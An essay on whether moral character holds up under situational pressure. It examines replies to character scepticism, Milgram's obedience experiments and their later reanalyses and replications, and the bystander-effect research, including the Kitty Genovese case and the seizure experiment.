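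The experimental evidence is weak on both sides of this exchange. According to Alfano in *A plague on both your houses*, the sceptics relied on priming, and Snow's defense leans heavily on the work of the psychologist John Bargh, much of which has failed to replicate.

According to the practical-reasoning reply, someone can consistently care about other people and still treat them very differently on different occasions. But if psychologists can't infer virtue from behavior, kind behavior doesn't prove virtue either. This is a difficulty for Turner and Pope, who infer caring largely from what people do. The reply also makes good conduct depend on good judgment, and a person who cares a great deal may still reason badly when she is frightened, tired or short of time.

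### Confusion and embarrassment

In 2005, the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver objected to the idea that "situational forces" explain the famous experiments better than ordinary mental states do. In one of the bystander experiments, for example, participants heard a woman apparently fall and cry out in the next room while a stranger beside them did nothing. The participant had to wonder whether he had misjudged what was happening. If he got up, he might look foolish, and he would imply that the stranger was behaving badly. Sabini and Silver wrote that people in these circumstances are "confused and inhibited by the anticipation of embarrassment". They added that people don't realize how strongly the fear of embarrassment affects them.

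On this account, several of the famous experiments exploit the same weakness, which appears when other people seem to see the situation differently. The experiments would then be weak evidence of whether a person keeps promises, stays faithful or returns a lost wallet when nobody is watching. The account also predicts that people will help much more readily when they can do so without contradicting anyone.

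Sabini and Silver concede a good deal to the sceptics, however, by accepting that morally insignificant features of a situation influence conduct. A disposition to let embarrassment stop you from helping an injured woman is certainly not a virtue. The weakness may not be narrow in practice, because people spend much of their lives in families, offices and other groups whose members would rather not make a scene. Embarrassment also can't explain the results of the studies of found coins and background noise.

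Sabini and Silver's explanation is more encouraging for the optimist than Aristotle's, because the people who stayed in their chairs may still have cared about the woman. People can also learn to recognize embarrassment and act despite it. But a value is not robust if mild social discomfort can stop people from acting on it. Embarrassment also restrains bad conduct, so someone who no longer feels it because they have power may feel freer both to help and to harm.

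### If-then profiles

Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had misunderstood his famous book to mean that people show no consistency. He later worked with Yuichi Shoda and others to develop the cognitive-affective personality system, a model that describes personality as a network of fairly lasting expectations, desires, goals and ways of interpreting events. Some feature of a situation activates part of the network, that part activates others, and the person acts. People respond to the features that mean something to them. Someone who is sensitive to criticism may react in the same defensive way at the office and at a bowling alley, even though the two places look very different to an observer.

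Mischel's team studied children at a summer treatment camp and recorded their aggression in particular situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Some children responded to teasing with verbal aggression and others did not. Mischel's model implies that a child's conduct will change from one situation to another even if their personality stays the same. The child's if-then profile, meaning their own pattern of responses to different situations, remains stable.

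Two people can help equally often on average but have opposite profiles across situations. Suppose Ruth and Omar work in the same office, and each has twenty chances to help a colleague in a year. In ten cases the colleague asks for help, and in the other ten the colleague is obviously struggling but doesn't ask. Ruth hates to intrude, so she helps nine times when asked and only three times when not. Omar resents requests, so he helps three times when asked and nine times when not.

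Both have helped on 12 of 20 occasions, so a psychologist who looks only at averages will find no difference between them. One who studies only requests will think Ruth much kinder than Omar, and one who studies only unprompted help will think the opposite. If both repeat their pattern the following year, each is highly predictable. Yet in an office where half the people behave like Ruth and half like Omar, the correlation between the two kinds of helping would be −1. Individuals can therefore be very stable even when cross-situational consistency is low.

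Daniel Russell and Nancy Snow use the model to defend Aristotle. Snow argues that Mischel's research provides evidence for a kind of trait that can include virtues. A virtue would be a lasting network of this sort that made a person respond well to whatever mattered in each situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the model leaves open whether most people's traits are broad or narrow, or good or bad, so Harman and Doris could accept much of it. The psychologist John Johnson complained in 1999 that the model mostly gives new names to ordinary ideas such as desire and belief. Alfano doubts that a framework developed with at-risk young people can support a theory of virtue in normal adults. That is a good reason to test the model on adults, but not to assume that it fails.

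A profile also covers only the situations in which someone has observed the person. Ruth's record doesn't show whether she would help a colleague if her manager told her not to. Knowing why she holds back would be more useful. If she holds back only because she is afraid of intruding, she will probably help a stranger who shouts for help in a city she has never visited. So the optimist needs to know what causes the behavior in the profile, and whether those causes would stay the same if Ruth became the manager.

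### Mixed traits

Christian Miller agrees with Doris that few people are virtuous, but he thinks most people still have broad traits, which he calls mixed traits. *Moral Character*, a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, identifies two core claims: that few ordinary people are compassionate, honest, cruel or dishonest, and that ordinary character consists of mixed traits. In a later paper, Miller (2023) argues that psychological research has shown character to be too complicated for the four usual Aristotelian categories of virtuous, continent, incontinent and vicious people.

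Miller's best-known example is helping. Choice's review of *Moral Character* (2014) describes a case in which an experimenter makes someone feel guilty about, say, breaking a camera, and soon afterwards that person is more inclined to help a stranger who has unknowingly dropped some candy. A compassionate person should not need guilt to help, since the stranger's need is the same either way, but a callous person would not help at all. Miller calls influences like guilt "enhancers" of a disposition to help that the person already has. Other feelings, such as the embarrassment that Sabini and Silver describe, can inhibit it.

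Doris could describe the same person as having one local trait for guilty moods and another for awkward company. Miller holds that a single cluster of beliefs and desires influences how that person acts whenever someone needs help. This difference should be testable. If Miller is right, a man who overcomes his fear of embarrassment should begin to help more in shops, at work and in the street, whereas if the man's traits are local, an improvement at work need not carry over elsewhere.

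*In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* points out that if most people's traits are mixed, most everyday judgments that someone is kind or cruel are false. The paper argues that these judgments do track real differences between people, and that Miller's evidence leaves out the kinds of compassion that matter to such judgments. This seems a fair criticism of the evidence about dropped candy, because people who call a friend compassionate are more likely to be thinking of, say, the week she spent looking after her sick neighbor. Her compassion might still be mixed, but a study of strangers and dropped candy can't establish whether it is.

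Mixed traits would be stable without being good, because a mind that reliably keeps what it has learned will also keep its faults. A man's disposition to help might last for fifty years, and so might his tendency to abandon people when helping them is embarrassing. Anyone who knew him well could predict both. His concern for others could still be a real value within this mixture, and he could perhaps strengthen it.

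### Whether the defenders made virtue untestable

Alfano criticizes both sides. He thinks the sceptics relied on studies that replicate poorly, and that most defenders should have said so but instead retreated into "unfalsifiable obscurantism". He means that they described virtue so that no evidence could count against it. Some declared experiments irrelevant in principle but still accepted anecdotes about virtuous people. Others invented a new explanation for each troublesome experiment after seeing the results. Alfano compares them to the creationists who looked for God in whatever science had not yet explained. His examples include Annas, Kamtekar and Sreenivasan. He exempts Russell, Snow and Miller from the general charge because they engaged with the wider research, but he says Russell openly describes his own theory of virtue as unfalsifiable.

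The accusation is fair for one popular defense, which holds that participants' compassion lost out to a competing virtue such as trust or obedience. If every failure of compassion counts as a success for some other virtue, no failure can be evidence that people lack virtue. The reply that virtue is rare has a similar problem, since no number of people behaving badly could show that nobody is virtuous.

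But Alfano's charge is too broad. Sreenivasan disputed the evidence against character traits and also offered some experimental evidence for them. Webber (2006) argued in *Virtue, character and situation* that recent experiments had given the traditional idea of character more predictive power than a behaviorist alternative. Further experiments could prove either of them wrong. Batson's delivery study also shows how to test an explanation that might otherwise look like an excuse, namely that participants were torn between obligations. If they had helped just as often when others were counting on them, that would have been evidence against this explanation.

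Researchers could test Sreenivasan's point about interpretation in much the same way. They could ask people which of twenty situations call for honesty, then observe them in those situations some weeks later. If each person's own answers predicted their conduct no better than the researchers' classification did, differences in interpretation would not explain the inconsistency. In *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue*, Alfano praises Stichter, who treats virtue as a skill, for proposing hypotheses in advance, which rules out inventing them to fit the results.

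Alfano also thinks the defenders missed a better argument. He cites research by John Rauthmann and colleagues on eight features of situations, including whether there is a job to do, whether someone might be deceived, and whether a potential romantic partner is present. By Alfano's account, these features explained 24 to 74 per cent of the variation in people's behavior, compared with 3 to 18 per cent for broad personality traits. They all give people reasons to act, unlike a smell or a background noise. Situations can therefore strongly affect people who are responding to reasons, as virtue ethicists say people do. But a chance to deceive someone also gives a cheat a reason to act, and these figures don't measure how much weight people give to anyone else's interests.

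## Milgram's obedience experiments and why participants continued

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, gave hundreds of volunteers strong reasons to act in opposite ways. A stranger seemed to be in pain and wanted to stop, but a scientist told the volunteer to keep hurting him. In the best-known versions, most volunteers continued to the end. Character sceptics count this among their strongest evidence, but psychologists still disagree about why the volunteers continued, and what we can infer about people's values depends on the answer.

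### The procedure and the first result

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes the first version. The participants were 40 men aged between 20 and 50, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and laborers. Milgram paid them $4.50 each for what they thought was a study of memory, and told them that the money was theirs whatever happened. A session went like this:

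1. The participant met an experimenter in a gray coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer. The two "volunteers" drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the accountant always became the learner.
2. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.
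3. The participant sat down at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The labels below them began at "Slight Shock" and reached "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches had only "XXX". He received a real shock of 45 volts as a sample.
4. He then tested the learner on pairs of words. The learner got about three in four answers wrong, and after each mistake the participant had to announce the voltage and give a shock one step higher than the last.
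5. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer.

The learner received no shocks. Whenever a participant balked, the experimenter used up to four scripted replies, or "prods", in a fixed order. He began with a polite "Please continue". Next he said that the experiment required the participant to carry on, and then that doing so was absolutely essential. His fourth and last prod was "You have no other choice, you must go on", and the session ended if that failed too.

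Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict what 100 Americans would do. On average they guessed that about one would continue to 450 volts. In the experiment, none of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts. Five stopped there, nine more stopped between 315 and 375 volts, and the other 26 continued to 450.

Many participants found the experiment extremely distressing. They sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and one man's became so violent that Milgram's team had to stop the session. An observer watched a confident businessman come close to nervous collapse within twenty minutes. He pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but he obeyed to the end. Milgram concluded that participants were often acting against their own values. The distress doesn't show this for everyone,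 because some obedient men stayed calm throughout.

Milgram had also adjusted the procedure until it produced a great deal of obedience. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) traces the procedure's development through the Yale archives. In a student pilot, about 60 per cent of participants finished, and Milgram noticed that some looked away from the learner, whom they could see through a translucent screen. He replaced the screen with a wall. When participants could neither see nor hear the learner, nearly all of them finished, so he added the pounding to bring the number down a little. The 65 per cent obedience rate in the first official version is therefore a poor guide to how often people obey cruel orders in general, but it does show that an ordinary group of men could be brought to obey such orders in under an hour, without threats.

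### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram went on to run more than twenty variations, most of them with 40 participants. In the usual arrangement the learner was still in the next room, but the participant could now hear him cry out. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the results of 21 variations, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in them, 323 went to the end, or 43.6 per cent. The rate varied enormously:

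| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| All the participants are women | 26 of 40 |
| The learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
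| The experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

In the version shown in the bottom row, nobody told participants to increase the shocks, and almost none of them went to the maximum. So a wish to hurt someone doesn't explain why so many continued in the other versions.

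Nick Haslam and colleagues then estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Fewer people obeyed when the experimenter left the voltage up to them, when he was out of the room, when a second experimenter disagreed, or when fellow teachers refused. Fewer also obeyed when the learner was physically closer or was someone they knew, and more obeyed when another person pressed the switch. Surprisingly, people were somewhat more obedient to a supposed fellow participant than to a researcher, though the team thinks this result may be unreliable. Neither the participant's sex nor the learner's saying at the outset that he had heart trouble had an independent effect. Obedience was about as high in a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, as it was at Yale.

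Factors involving the learner predicted obedience about as well as factors involving the experimenter. This suggests that participants still cared about the learner, since indifferent people would have had little reason to stop sooner when he was sitting nearby. However, his closeness probably also made the pain harder to doubt, which complicates this interpretation.

The comparison has several problems. Four of the eight features that mattered appeared in only one variation each, so nobody can separate their effects from whatever else was unusual about those sessions. The variation with friends and relatives, which Milgram left out of his book, had only 20 participants. Russell also describes recordings in which the experimenter improvised by using prods out of order, inventing new ones, and once leaving the room as if to ask the learner whether he was willing to go on. In the version with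 women, the experimenter insisted 26 times that one participant continue, so men and women may have obeyed at equal rates under different amounts of pressure.

The table shows that average obedience depends heavily on the situation. Because each person took part only once, it doesn't show whether a man who refused to continue when the learner was in the next room would also have refused when someone else was pressing the switch.

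### Replications that stopped at 150 volts

Ethics committees would no longer allow researchers to repeat Milgram's full procedure, because it put participants under too much stress. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) therefore stopped each session as soon as it was clear whether the participant would go on after 150 volts. He chose this point because of the results from one of Milgram's best-known versions, in which the learner first demands to be let out after the 150-volt shock. Of the 40 people in that version, 33 continued past this point, and 26 of those 33 went to the end.

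As further precautions, he screened out people who seemed likely to find the experience too upsetting, and told the rest three times that they could leave and keep their money. Even so, 28 of the 40 people in his main condition (70 per cent) were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. In another condition, participants first watched a supposed fellow volunteer refuse to go on, and 19 of 30 continued anyway. This is puzzling, because obedience fell to 10 per cent in Milgram's experiment when two teachers refused. Perhaps one dissenter isn't enough, or perhaps many of Burger's participants would have stopped later.

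Dariusz Doliński and colleagues published a similar study from Poland in 2017. Their machine had ten buttons, and 72 of the 80 participants (90 per cent) pressed the last one, which stood for 150 volts. This figure is not directly comparable with Burger's 70 per cent, because Burger counted people who were ready to continue after the 150-volt shock, while the Polish team counted people who gave it.

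Grzyb and colleagues (2025) varied where the experiment took place and how the researchers justified it. Obedience was again close to the levels Milgram had observed, and neither the location nor the justification made a significant difference. This agrees with the Bridgeport result and bears on a leading explanation of Milgram's findings, discussed below, which depends on participants believing in the project.

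If Burger's participants had dropped out after 150 volts at the same rate as Milgram's, about 55 per cent of them would have reached the end, but there is no way to check because Burger stopped the experiment at that point. Seven of Milgram's 40 participants went past 150 volts and refused later, and Burger's method would have counted all seven as obedient. A person who continues after one demand to be let out may simply need longer to make up his mind, and a short study can't distinguish him from someone who would have carried on through the screams and the silence. The twenty switches Burger left out would help show whether concern for another person eventually leads people to refuse.

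Doris, Laura Niemi and Edouard Machery count 20 replications of varying closeness in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. In one, many participants followed instructions to make discouraging remarks to a job applicant until he failed a test and lost his chance of work. In another, many contestants on what they believed was a game show gave shocks in front of a studio audience. The basic finding, that a large share of people will follow instructions to harm someone who objects, seems about as secure as anything in the situationist literature.

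### Whether participants believed the shocks were real

In 1968, the psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland objected that a participant who thought the experiment was a charade did nothing cruel by pressing the switches. They argued that people would have assumed, perhaps only vaguely, that Yale would never let anyone come to serious harm. Milgram replied that 80.1 per cent of participants later said they had thought the shocks were definitely or probably real. The men in his first experiment had also rated the pain of the last shocks they gave at an average of 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14.

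The dispute revived when researchers went back to the archives. Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, discussed an unpublished analysis in which Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared participants who fully believed they were causing pain with those who did not. In 18 of the 23 variations, the full believers gave lower shocks on average. If belief made no difference, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur by chance only about once in 190 times. However, this count does not show how large the differences were.

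Gina Perry's team examined 656 questionnaires that participants completed after the experiments. According to spiked's *The Nazis were not 'just following orders'* (2020), 56 per cent had refused to continue at some point, and those who thought the shocks were hurting the learner were two and a half times more likely to refuse. In PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), Perry said that participants made commonsense judgments based on how convincing they found the experiment.

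Niemi, Machery and Doris disagree. They say that participants overwhelmingly reported believing the setup, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would have been so upset if they knew the shocks were fake.

Both sides depend heavily on what participants told Milgram afterwards, but they describe it very differently. The breakdown in Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, helps to explain why. Among those who defied the experimenter, 62.5 per cent said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, compared with 47.9 per cent of those who obeyed. Including people who had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real raises the figures to about 85 and 74 per cent. Perry's team can cite the gap in full belief, while Niemi and her coauthors can cite the roughly three quarters of obedient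 participants who thought they were probably hurting someone.

In the same figures, a little under 40 per cent of full believers obeyed to the end, compared with a little over half of everyone else. That gap is smaller than "two and a half times" suggests, so the ratio probably refers to odds, or to a comparison with a narrower group of doubters. Even if doubt caused the whole gap and every participant had fully believed, overall obedience would have fallen only from about 44 to about 38 per cent, so doubt seems to explain some of the obedience but not most of it.

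The figures depend on participants' own accounts, which may be unreliable. Participants filled in the questionnaire after learning that the shocks were fake, and those who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to remember having had doubts. That would exaggerate the gap. On the other hand, some participants may have told Milgram what they thought he wanted to hear.

Interviews recorded straight after the sessions avoid part of this problem. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of these interviews, 46 of them with obedient participants. Of the obedient participants, 72 per cent said at least once that the learner hadn't really been harmed. This supports Perry if they meant that the shocks were fake. But they may have meant that the shocks hurt without doing damage, and may have been repeating the experimenter,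 who had assured everyone that the shocks did no lasting damage.

Russell and Robert Gregory argue instead that participants didn't need to believe in the shocks for the experiment to work, because the wall and the acting meant they couldn't be sure either way. Anyone who continued while uncertain was risking someone else's safety. One participant, whose learner was a friend, said he didn't believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just continue, the participant replied, "I can't take that chance."

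This is a good answer to the claim that doubters did nothing wrong. It also fits the participants' distress better than either extreme, since people who are unsure whether they are torturing someone have good reason to be distressed. But Russell goes too far in saying that it wasn't important whether anyone believed the learner was being hurt. A participant who thought there was a 1% chance that the learner was in pain took a much smaller risk than one who was certain, and it would be unfair to say that they cared equally little.

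Participants who doubted that the learner was suffering may not have felt full concern for him, or any at all. Perry found that those who were surest he was suffering tended to stop sooner, as one would expect if people cared about him. This gives the optimist some support. But more than a third of those who were surest continued to the end, and doubt cannot explain why they did.

### Milgram's agentic state

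Milgram's explanation, developed most fully in his 1974 book, was that people who accept an authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they feel they are carrying out someone else's wishes and are no longer responsible for what they do. They still have moral concerns, but these are now about how well they are doing what the authority asks. Milgram thought that features of the experiment such as the payment, the agreement to take part and the small increase in shock from one switch to the next helped to keep people in this role.

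Some evidence suggests that participants continued because they were obeying the experimenter. Far fewer went on to the maximum shock when he left the room, and almost none did when he gave no orders. In the interviews that Hollander and Turowetz studied, just under 60 per cent of the obedient participants said at some point that they had been following instructions. People also say this to excuse themselves, so it is weak evidence of what they were thinking at the time.

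Other evidence fits Milgram's theory of the agentic state badly. If people hand over responsibility for the learner to the experimenter, it is hard to see why they sweat and groan over what happens to him, or why it matters so much whether he is in the same room. Milgram could answer that some people enter the state only partly and feel the strain. That may be true, but then the theory doesn't predict who will obey or when. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiment* (Dolan, 2016) describes research on the recordings of 117 participants, in which both obedient and defiant people resisted the experimenter, so the obedient ones were not simply passive.

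If Milgram was right, authority overrode the participants' values. The businessman who muttered "let's stop it" did not want to hurt anyone. He still felt concern for the learner and protested, but his concern no longer controlled what he did. This is a serious problem for the claim that caring holds under pressure, because no one had threatened him. Milgram's explanation would also mean that concern for the learner could guide participants again once the authority was gone, which is roughly what happened when the experimenter left the room.

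### Engaged followership

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram misdescribed what his participants were doing. According to their theory of engaged followership, people continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals more than with the learner, and thought they were contributing to something worthwhile. Haslam, Reicher and Birney set out the evidence in *Questioning authority*. Their best argument comes from the experimenter's prods to continue. If people were disposed to follow orders, a clearer order should have worked better, but participants were less likely to comply the more a prod resembled an order, and the least effective was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

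The evidence from Milgram's own sessions is weaker than it looks. The experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had just resisted the other three, so his clearest order always went to his most stubborn participants and was likely to fail more often. The fourth prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on," was also plainly false, and it practically invited participants to reply that they did have a choice.

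Haslam, Reicher and Birney avoided the problem of order by running a separate experiment in which each participant received only one of the four prods. Participants had to choose negative words to describe groups of people, which became harder to justify as the groups became more pleasant. The most successful prod was "The experiment requires that you continue", which appeals to the scientific purpose. This is better evidence, although describing a pleasant group negatively is very different from believing you are giving a screaming man electric shocks.

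The account also explains the results of several of Milgram's variations. People presumably identify less with an experimenter who has left the building, and more with a learner who is sitting beside them or is an old friend. These predictions are reasonable, but most other theories make them too. A more distinctive prediction is that people should be more willing to continue when they respect the science. *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings* (Dolan, 2024) reports a series of studies led by Megan Birney in which people followed instructions more readily when doing so served a "hard" science. Grzyb and colleagues, however, found no significant effect when they changed the setting and justification, and moving the experiment from Yale to Bridgeport made little difference either. If identification with science were the main reason people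 obeyed, obedience should have fallen more when the scientific case was weaker.

Engaged followership implies that participants' values were redirected toward another good. Someone who cares about both the learner and the advancement of knowledge might decide, with great discomfort, that the knowledge justifies the learner's pain. The discomfort is consistent with this explanation, since people often feel terrible about a sacrifice they think is justified. After Milgram explained to participants how important his research was, many came to accept what they had done and even became enthusiastic about it.

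For the optimist, this explanation is better than Milgram's in that the participants were still acting on values, some of them admirable. But it is also more troubling, because anyone who offered them a good enough cause could turn those values against a stranger, and people who think they are doing right have less reason to stop. Alexander Haslam and his coauthors give the example of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to their deaths. A theory of reluctant obedience explains little about people like Eichmann, who challenged his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary.

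### Broken rules on the recordings

If participants continued because they believed in the science, one would expect them to follow the procedure carefully. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy tested this by listening to 136 recordings from four similar versions of the experiment. Petrova (2026) summarizes their *Political Psychology* paper, *From legitimate to illegitimate violence*, in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. For each shock, the participant was supposed to follow five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch, and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever someone skipped a step or carried it out in a way that made it useless.

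No obedient participant followed the procedure throughout. They always pressed the switch, but on average they broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences. Most often, they read out the next question while the learner was screaming. The learner could hardly have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock. Participants who later quit broke the rules in 30.6 per cent of the sequences they completed, and several of them broke no rules before they refused.

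Kaposi and Sumeghy infer that the memory study had collapsed and that the obedient participants were no longer hurting the learner for the sake of science. The experimenter seldom corrected the participants. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence trapped them in a situation where the stated rules no longer applied but they were still expected to give shocks, which amounted to a kind of coercion.

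The difference between 48.4 and 30.6 per cent may not mean that quitters were more careful, because they left before most of the difficult part. Violations were rare in both groups while the learner was quiet, became much more common when he began to protest, and stayed common after he fell silent. Suppose that everyone, obedient or not, breaks the rules in 20 per cent of the first ten sequences and 60 per cent of the rest. Someone who gives all 30 shocks would average about 47 per cent, and someone who stops after 13 would average about 29. That is almost the difference Kaposi and Sumeghy report, even though these two people behave identically until one of them leaves. To show that quitters were more careful, one would have to compare the groups at the same points in the session.

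The finding that every obedient participant broke the rules doesn't depend on this comparison, and it is hard to explain by engaged followership. Someone who wanted to help science could have waited for the screaming to stop before reading the question. Still, people who believe in a project can carry it out badly when they are frightened, and participants may have read quickly over the screams to finish sooner. Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that one can't tell from the recordings whether people broke the rules from stress, forgetfulness or a deliberate attempt to cope.

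Kaposi had earlier studied the experimenter's side of 140 sessions. In The Open University's *'Please continue'*, he reports that the experimenter used this polite phrase nearly three times as often as all the other prods combined, and that it almost always worked. When the experimenter tried to argue with participants, they tended to leave. He made almost no attempt to inspire them and hardly ever bullied them. Kaposi thinks the phrase was harmful because, in using it, the experimenter ignored whatever the participant had just said. In one session, a woman who had given 405 volts and heard no reply asked whether the learner was all right. The experimenter told her to please continue, and she announced 420 volts.

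The same caution applies here, because the experimenter said "Please continue" first, often to people who were only hesitating. But however well the phrase worked on average, the exchange shows that the woman was concerned enough to ask about the learner. She lacked a way to turn her question into a refusal when the only other person in the room treated it as unimportant. This is close to Sabini and Silver's view that people are reluctant to contradict someone who seems to see the situation differently. On this account, authority did override participants' values, as Milgram thought, but it did so through a series of small failures to insist, without changing how participants saw their responsibility.

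Participants may have continued for different reasons. Of the 26 men who finished the first experiment, some may have doubted the shocks were real, some may have thought the research was worth it, and some may have desperately wanted to stop but didn't know how to say so. More than one reason could also apply to the same person, since someone who trusts scientists will find it easier both to believe in the project and to assume that nobody is being hurt.

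The people who refused are just as important for the optimist, but much less is known about them. One man in Milgram's first study said that he would "chicken out", apologized, offered to return his check and explained, "I can't do that to a man." Another said that the learner was suffering and that it wasn't fair to shock him. Perry also found that wanting to spare the learner pain was a significant reason for refusing. These participants are good candidates for people whose caring held under pressure, though they refused only after giving at least 300 volts. Milgram didn't test them in a different kind of difficult situation, so his experiment can't show whether they would have resisted as firmly there.

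## Whether bystanders help strangers in trouble

Nobody gives orders in the bystander experiments, whereas Milgram's participants had a scientist in the room telling them to continue. Helping usually takes a few minutes and perhaps causes some embarrassment, so people who care about strangers ought to find it easy. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané reported that many people didn't help, and that a person was less likely to help when there seemed to be more witnesses. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. People often confuse it with the claim that victims in a crowd usually get no help.

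### The murder of Kitty Genovese

The confusion goes back to a New York Times story about the murder of Kitty Genovese. Winston Moseley killed her early on March 13, 1964, in Kew Gardens, Queens, New York. Two weeks later the Times reported that 38 respectable citizens had watched for more than half an hour while he attacked her three times, and that nobody phoned the police until she was dead.

In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) compared this story with the trial transcript and other legal records. Moseley attacked twice, not three times. The prosecution called five witnesses from the apartments overlooking the street. Three of them had seen Moseley and Genovese together, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One saw two people standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Another shouted at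 Moseley and scared him off. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily around the corner, out of the witnesses' sight. Moseley found her in a stairwell and attacked her again, and only one known witness could have seen this second attack. She was still alive when the police arrived.

It is less clear whether anyone called the police after the first attack. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, has sworn that his father did, and other residents have made similar claims, but these accounts emerged decades later. Some neighbors probably did fail her. Charles Skoller, an assistant district attorney at the time, thought many people had heard the screams. He also said prosecutors kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" might have distracted the jury. According to Lumen Learning's *The Bystander Effect and Altruism*, in 2016 the Times called its own reporting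 "flawed".

The story appeared in all ten popular textbooks that Manning and colleagues checked. They point out that correcting it does not undermine the experiments it inspired, since those experiments produced their own evidence.

### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University and told them they would be discussing personal problems at college. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to keep the discussion anonymous. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he would not be listening.

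The other voices were recordings. One was of a student who admitted, sounding embarrassed, that he was prone to seizures. When his second turn came he began to stammer, asked for help, choked, said he was going to die, and went quiet. The participant could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. An assistant sat at the end of the corridor, and the researchers timed how long the participant took to come out and report the seizure, stopping after six minutes.

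The main comparison involved only women, who believed that different numbers of other people were listening:

| Other listeners | Participants | Responded before the victim's voice cut off | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 per cent of those who thought four others were listening did. Nobody who had waited three minutes after the seizure went on to report it.

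The women who stayed in their rooms seemed to care about the victim. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were, if anything, more upset than the women who had reported the seizure. In their view, the women who had not reported it were still torn between leaving the victim to suffer and making fools of themselves by overreacting, and had never decided to ignore him. This was only an impression, and these women may also have been nervous because the experimenter had just found them doing nothing. Even so, they would probably not have trembled if the victim's fate had meant nothing to them.

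Participants might also have suspected a trick, as some of Milgram's did. On a checklist afterwards, 20 of 65 people said it had crossed their minds that the seizure was "some sort of fake", though by then they had learned that it was. The groups did not differ significantly in the thoughts they ticked, so suspicion doesn't easily explain why women in the larger groups were slower to help.

Two other results favor the situationists. Participants said the presence of other listeners had not affected them, although it plainly had. Personality scales, including one for social responsibility, did not predict who would help quickly. Of 16 measures of personality and background, only the size of the community where a student grew up was related to speed, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 16. Still, a questionnaire can hardly be expected to predict a single act.

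### Why other witnesses make people hesitate

Darley and Latané explained the result by diffusion of responsibility. A lone witness knows that nobody will help if she doesn't. When five people are listening, each can suppose that someone else has already gone for help, and each would bear only part of the blame if nobody had. The intercom made the experiment a fairly clean test of this explanation, because participants could not see how anyone else was reacting.

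Even young children seem to reason in this way. In *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations*, five-year-olds nearly always helped an adult when they were alone with her, and helped less often when bystanders who could have helped were present. When a barrier kept the bystanders from helping, the children helped as much as they did alone. Shyness in front of an audience would not explain this, since the audience was still there.

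A different process can operate when witnesses see one another. Each may be worried but try to look calm while working out what is happening, and then take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The experiment with the fallen woman, which Sabini and Silver explained by embarrassment, is a good example. The Conversation's *Bad Samaritans* reports that about 70 per cent of people who were alone went to help her, compared with 40 per cent of those paired with another stranger and 7 per cent of those paired with an actor who ignored the crash.

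These explanations have different implications for the optimist's premise. Someone misled by other people's calm has misjudged the facts, and may care a great deal about anyone she believes is hurt. Someone who leaves the job to others knows that a person needs help. Leaving it to them can be sensible, because five people running down a corridor to help are not much more use than one. But if her concern subsides whenever somebody else might act, it is not very robust.

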